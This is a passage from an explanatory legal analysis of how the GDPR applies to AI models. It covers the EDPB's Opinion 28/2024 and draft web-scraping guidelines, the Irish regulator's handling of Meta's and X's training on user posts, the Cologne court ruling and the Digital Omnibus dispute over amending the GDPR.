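**The same company deploys the model.** If the authority orders the company to delete the data, the company cannot keep using them in the chatbot. Without such an order, the authority must examine whether training and deployment have separate purposes and how far the first breach affects later use. If the company relies on legitimate interest for the deployment, the unlawful training counts in the balancing test but does not automatically make the deployment unlawful.

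**Another company deploys it.** A car dealer licenses the chatbot for its website. The dealer is responsible for its own processing and should check where the training data came from and whether an authority or court has found a breach. How thorough the check must be depends on the risk. The law firm Simmons & Simmons objects in *Do LLMs actually store data?* that examining someone else's training would take considerable effort. A small dealer could do little more than read the developer's documents and search for published decisions. For a low-risk use that may be enough, although the Board does not say so.

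**The developer makes the model anonymous before it is used.** If running the chatbot involves no personal data, the GDPR does not apply to its operation, and the unlawful training should not affect later use. The GDPR still applies to any personal data customers type in, but the unlawful training does not make processing that data unlawful. The authority can still penalise the developer for the training, and does not have to accept its claim that the model is anonymous.

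The Hamburg thesis mattered so much to companies because of the third scenario. If language models never contained personal data, they would all fall under that scenario, and a business could use an unlawfully trained model without checking its history. The Board allows this only if the developer can prove that the model is anonymous. Developers therefore have a strong reason to invest in anonymity, but one that broke the law in collecting data could still keep its product.

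### What the Opinion leaves out

Paragraph 17 lists five subjects that the Opinion does not analyse:

- special categories of data
- automated decisions about people, including profiling
- whether a company may reuse data for a purpose other than the original one
- data protection impact assessments, which the GDPR requires before high-risk processing
- data protection by design, the duty to build safeguards in from the start

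The discussion of unlawful training is also narrow, covering only training without a legal basis and not other breaches, such as a failure to inform people.

The first omission is the most serious for developers that scrape the web. The Board recalled a ruling on bulk data collection from the same 2023 Meta case. If a company cannot separate sensitive from ordinary data when it collects them, one sensitive item brings the whole set under the prohibition in Article 9, unless an exception applies. A large scrape of public web pages will almost certainly contain such an item. A developer could therefore pass all three steps of the legitimate interest test and still have no right to use the dataset. The Board told authorities to take the ruling into account, but did not explain how a developer could comply with it.

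## Scraping rules, Irish cases and the dispute over changing the GDPR, 2025–2026

When the Irish authority asked the Board for Opinion 28/2024, it was already dealing with two companies that wanted to train AI on their own users' posts. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, had announced its plan in advance and then paused it. X, formerly Twitter, had started training before the authority stepped in.

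### Meta's pause and restart

In May 2024 Meta began telling European users that from 26 June it would train its AI models on what adults had posted publicly on Facebook and Instagram. It relied on legitimate interest, so anyone who disagreed had to fill in an objection form. The privacy group noyb filed complaints in eleven countries. Meta paused the plan on 14 June at the Irish authority's request.

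The Board accepted in the Opinion that legitimate interest could support AI training, which gave Meta a basis for resuming its plans. In April 2025 Meta announced that it would start training on 27 May, using adults' public posts and comments and their conversations with its chatbot, but not private messages between friends or data from the accounts of people under 18.

On 21 May the Irish authority listed the changes it had obtained from Meta in the meantime. Meta had improved its notices, made the objection form easier to use and given people longer to object. It had also agreed to remove identifying details from the data, filter the training set and the model's output, and revise its risk assessments. Meta had to report in October 2025 on how well these measures worked. The authority let the training go ahead without declaring it lawful.

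These safeguards are similar to those the Board suggested five months earlier. They work best for people with an account. Someone who has never joined Facebook but appears in a cousin's public post gets no notification and may not know there is anything to object to.

A consumer organisation in North Rhine-Westphalia asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne for an urgent order to stop Meta's AI training. The court refused on 23 May 2025. It drew on the Opinion and found that Meta had a legitimate interest, that no less intrusive method would work as well, and that Meta's interest outweighed its users' interests. The posts were already public, Meta had removed names and email addresses, and users could object or make their posts private. For sensitive data about other people, the court applied reasoning from a case about search engines, *GC and Others*, and held that the prohibition in Article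 9 takes effect only once the person concerned asks for the data to be removed.

The ruling shows that a court can apply the Opinion in a developer's favour, but the court made only a summary assessment in urgent proceedings. The court's reading of Article 9 is the most debatable part of the ruling, because it leaves people to find and report data they may not know Meta holds.

### X and Grok

Starting in May 2024, X trained its chatbot Grok on European users' public posts. In August the Irish authority went to the Irish High Court, and X agreed to suspend its use of posts collected between 7 May and 1 August. On 4 September X made that commitment permanent, and the authority ended the case and sent its questions on AI models to the Board.

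The High Court therefore never ruled on whether the training had been lawful. The authority opened a formal inquiry into that question in April 2025, and a second in February 2026 into sexualised images of real people that Grok had generated. Meta had wanted to do much the same as X with similar data, but it asked first and received a list of safeguards instead of being taken to court.

### What Irish supervision has found

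Most of the Irish authority's AI work looks more like the Meta case than the X case. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation*, which the Data Protection Commission published in September 2026, describes the authority's supervision as voluntary talks with companies before they launch a product, separate from formal inquiries. Between 2021 and 2025 it held such talks on about 180 AI products and services, from companies including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, TikTok and DeepSeek. The authority says most of these talks ended in recommendations.

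Cathal Ryan, deputy commissioner of Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC), told a conference that AI accounts for a quarter of the authority's contact with companies, and generative AI for 79% of that quarter (Linkomies, *Ireland DPC prioritises AI and prepares to issue a report*). The most common problem seems to be a lack of transparency. Woollacott (2026), in *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements*, reports that 72% of supervision decisions involved transparency. Some companies had a reason to say little, because fraudsters who know how a detection system works may be able to evade it. The DPC replied that explaining afterwards does not make up for failing to inform people beforehand.

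These numbers measure activity rather than results. The authority's recommendations are not orders, and the talks are confidential, so outsiders cannot verify its claim that compliance improved.

A statement of 4 December 2026 on AI agents gives a better idea of what the talks can achieve. These agents carry out tasks for a user and may need access to the user's email or messages. Several companies had planned to train models on private messages that their agents or similar tools had read. The Data Protection Commission told them that this would break the GDPR, and they promised not to. An agent that reads a user's inbox also reads messages from other people, who are unlikely to know that the agent exists.

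Several companies also promised not to train on special categories of data, such as health data from a connected app. The authority was less absolute on this point, saying companies may use such data only "in full compliance with the GDPR". It did not name the companies, and talks were continuing.

### The draft guidelines on web scraping

Meta and X already held the posts they wanted to use. Most developers also collect text from other people's websites, a practice the Opinion had covered only briefly. The Board returned to the subject on 7 July 2026 with *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI*, a draft for public consultation.

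The draft applies to private organisations that scrape the web to train or adapt generative AI, hire someone else to do so, or reuse a dataset that another organisation has scraped. It does not cover public bodies, or data brokers that collect datasets without training models themselves. It also excludes an organisation's use of its own data, so it would not have applied to the Meta or X cases.

A developer that hires a scraper and gives it instructions is normally the controller. If the developer instead buys a finished dataset, the seller is responsible for collecting the data and the developer for what it then does with it. The developer still needs its own legal basis.

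The Board expects that basis to be legitimate interest in most cases. It almost entirely rules out consent, and adds that posting something on a publicly accessible page does not count as consent to AI training.

#### Before and after collection

Before scraping, a developer should consider whether synthetic data would be enough. It should then define what it needs, map the data it expects to find, and filter out categories it does not need, such as bank transactions or locations. It should also avoid whole types of website whose content inherently includes unnecessary personal data, such as social networks used mainly by children.

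During and after collection, the developer should run filters that recognise data by their format. Phone numbers and social security numbers are fairly easy to detect this way, but a sentence about a neighbour's divorce is harder to detect. Where feasible, the developer should also anonymise or pseudonymise real data, or replace them with synthetic data.

The Board does not object to large datasets as such, but an open-ended crawler, which follows every link it finds, makes it hard for a developer to know what it has collected. The Board admits that it is "not obvious" how such a developer can prove compliance, but still requires it to do so. Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) criticises the Board for imposing this requirement despite that admission. The criticism seems fair here, although the alternative would be to excuse developers from accountability because they had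 collected too much to check.

#### Sites that refuse scraping

Website operators can use a file called robots.txt to ask automated programs to stay away, or block them with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant for humans. The Board tells developers not to scrape sites that clearly object in such ways.

Paragraphs 104 to 106 of the Opinion already listed respect for robots.txt as a possible safeguard in the balancing test, along with leaving out risky publications and intrusive sites, limiting collection by date and keeping an opt-out list. The draft moves respect for robots.txt to the section on data minimisation, which is a legal duty, so it may no longer count in a company's favour in the balancing test.

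It is unclear how firm the duty is. The body of the draft uses "should", while its summary lists the same step among measures that "could" help. Ignoring a refusal counts against the developer either way, because the Board concludes that if a platform blocks scrapers and says it does not allow AI training, its users cannot reasonably expect anyone to train on their posts. The absence of a robots.txt file, however, is not consent.

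The draft adds safeguards that paragraphs 104 to 106 lacked. Developers could leave out pages that require a login, and data that people don't realise are accessible, such as timestamps that a platform supplies to scrapers but not to ordinary visitors. They could also publish an updated list of the sites they scraped.

The Board also gives an example of a developer that would generally pass the balancing test. The developer trains a text model only on freely accessible material that people have manifestly made public, respects copyright objections, limits memorisation and names its sources. This example is more helpful than the Opinion, but a developer that crawls much of the web could hardly show that everyone in its dataset had made their own data public. In the opposite example, a company that collects online voice recordings to build a voice generator and takes no extra precautions cannot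 rely on legitimate interest.

#### When a developer need not notify people

An organisation that obtains personal data from a source other than the person concerned must normally inform that person. Article 14(5)(b) GDPR makes an exception where this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. A developer relying on this exception must weigh the effort, for the dataset as a whole, against the effect on people of not being informed. The number of people, the age of the data and the safeguards are all relevant.

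Two examples show when the Board would accept a public notice instead of direct contact. In the first, a developer collects posts going back 20 years from social media and forums, without names or other direct identifiers. A public notice is enough because the developer has no way of contacting the thousands or millions of people involved. In the second, a developer adapts a model using two years of discussion among 5,000 members of a closed group, with their full names and email addresses. This developer must write to the members because it is able to contact them.

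The notice must identify the sources as precisely as possible and describe the crawler. The Board also recommends a searchable list of web addresses, so that people can check whether a developer has scraped their blog. Without such a list, a public notice is of little use to people who have never heard of the developer.

The Board warns developers not to rely on the exception routinely. Those who run large, general scrapes probably will, because the conditions in the first example are typical of such scrapes.

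### Sensitive data and the search-engine ruling

Under the 2023 Meta judgment, one sensitive item can bring a whole scraped dataset under Article 9, a problem the Opinion left unsolved. The draft offers developers a partial solution, which relies on the 2019 judgment in *GC and Others*.

In that case, people had asked Google to remove links to web pages containing sensitive information about them. The Court of Justice held that the prohibition in Article 9 applies to search engines, but only within the operator's "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". Google's duty arose from listing a page in results for a person's name, and it had to examine the matter when that person asked. It did not have to check every page on the internet before linking to it.

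The Board thinks this reasoning can extend to sensitive data that a scraper collects by accident, despite measures to avoid them. A developer has to show that:

- its processing has relevant similarities to that of a search engine
- any collection of sensitive data is incidental and residual, never intended
- it is difficult or impossible to tell in advance whether such data are present
- it takes the measures within its power to stop the data from spreading

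The last condition requires work at every stage. If a developer's filters miss a forum post in which a woman describes her depression, the developer must delete the post from the dataset as soon as it identifies it, including when she plausibly indicates that it concerns her health. It must also filter the model's output and test whether anyone can extract the information from the model. Once the model is in use, the developer must keep monitoring it and tighten the filters if her illness appears in an answer. The Board adds that developers may later have to remove such data from the model itself, if the technology allows.

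Slaughter and May's *Caught in the web* reads this as a new distinction between intentional processing of sensitive data, which always needs an exception under Article 9, and residual processing, which is not necessarily unlawful without one. The Cologne court went further and made the prohibition depend on a request, whereas the Board expects developers to look for sensitive data on their own initiative.

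The weak point is the comparison with search engines. Google can remove a link so that the page no longer appears in those results, but when a developer deletes the woman's post from its dataset, whatever the model has already learned from it stays in the model behind a filter. The Board requires "relevant similarities" without saying which ones training has, so a cautious developer cannot be sure that it can use the argument. The draft also does not explain how this approach fits with the 2023 Meta judgment. The approach is still more workable than a prohibition that nearly every large language model would break.

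The consultation closed on 30 October 2026, and the text remains a draft until the Board adopts a final version. In October the Board issued a four-page summary of the draft for developers, in the short, practical style it had promised in Helsinki. *EDPB tells AI developers to avoid sites that block scraping with robots.txt* (Rijo, 2026) describes the summary.

### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025, while the Board was working out how the GDPR applies to AI, the European Commission proposed changing the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to several EU digital laws. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Commission expects the package to save €5 billion by 2029. Two of its changes to the GDPR matter most for AI models.

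#### The definition of personal data

The Commission wanted to amend Article 4(1) so that information would not be personal data for an organisation that could not reasonably identify the person, even if somebody else could. It said this would put the Court's *EDPS v SRB* judgment into law. An AI company that received posts without the authors' names might then argue that the GDPR did not apply to its training.

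In February 2026 the Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor opposed the proposed new definition of personal data in Joint Opinion 2/2026. They thought the definition went beyond the Court's case law. The Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, said it "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data" (quoted in White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). Talus said simplification should not come at the expense of fundamental rights and urged the legislators to reject the new definition.

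The Council, which represents member states' governments, dropped it within weeks. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed the decision in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council confirmed the decision in its negotiating position of 21 October 2026, but added new rules on pseudonymisation. Rudl writes in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) that these rules are meant to make AI training easier, and that the Board is to provide technical and legal advice on them.

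There is a reasonable case for the Commission's definition. Applying the full set of GDPR duties to a hospital that cannot identify anyone in a dataset does little for the hospital or the people in the data. In *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler*, the employers' organisation Svenskt Näringsliv said that the Council was moving in entirely the wrong direction. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) complained that the Council's spring text had moved much of the reform into explanatory recitals and Board guidance, while expanding the Board's mandate. But a definition that depends on each company's abilities is hard for outsiders to check, and a company could lose track of its duties as identification gets easier. The Board can also revise guidance more easily than legislators can correct a definition.

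#### AI as a legitimate interest

The Commission also proposed a new Article 88c (Article 88bis in the Council's text), under which companies could rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI. Separately, its proposed Article 9(2)(k) would create an exception for sensitive data that remain in AI training sets, the same problem for which the Board drew on *GC and Others*.

The Board and the Supervisor were less hostile to Article 88c and, according to Agence Europe (2026), favoured it provided that safeguards were in place. The member states were stricter at first and rejected the article in their compromise text of 15 April 2026. Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* described the rejection as final, but Ireland took over the Council presidency in July, and by October the provision was back.

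Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Daten-Omnibus* that the new article appeals to companies because it would put the use of legitimate interest for training into the law. Many developers already rely on legitimate interest, but its use for training is legally disputed. Irish ministers also argued that the package as a whole would cut costs and help European firms compete.

In noyb's *AI* (2026), the group's founder, Max Schrems, calls the Council's text "a digital expropriation of Europeans". The group argues that AI companies' interests would automatically prevail, even over people who have never been their customers and for data entered decades ago. It says the large American companies that hold the most data would benefit most. It dismisses the text's safeguards because they refer to duties that already exist under Article 21 (the right to object) and Article 24 (the general duty to put compliance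 measures in place).

The word "automatically" is probably too strong. Article 88bis refers to Article 6(1)(f), which includes the balancing test, and Rudl reports that Article 6 would remain the legal basis. ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* concluded that the Commission's version would clarify the law without transforming it, since people still don't expect companies to train on their data. But noyb's point about safeguards is stronger. The Commission's version included an unconditional right to object, whereas Article 21 normally requires people to give grounds relating to their own situation.

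The change may also help developers less than its supporters hope. Under the Opinion, developing a chatbot can already be a legitimate interest. Developers are more likely to fail to show that the processing is necessary or that their interest outweighs people's rights, and Article 88bis would not obviously solve either problem. It would do so only if courts took it as a sign that legislators had weighed the interests in favour of AI.

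Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, according to Rudl, although noyb lists Germany among the supporters of the AI provision. Both accounts may be right, because Germany's known objections concerned cookies and the lack of a prior impact assessment.

The European Parliament expects to adopt its own position in February 2027. Negotiations between Parliament, the Council and the Commission can start only after that, and any of these provisions may still change.
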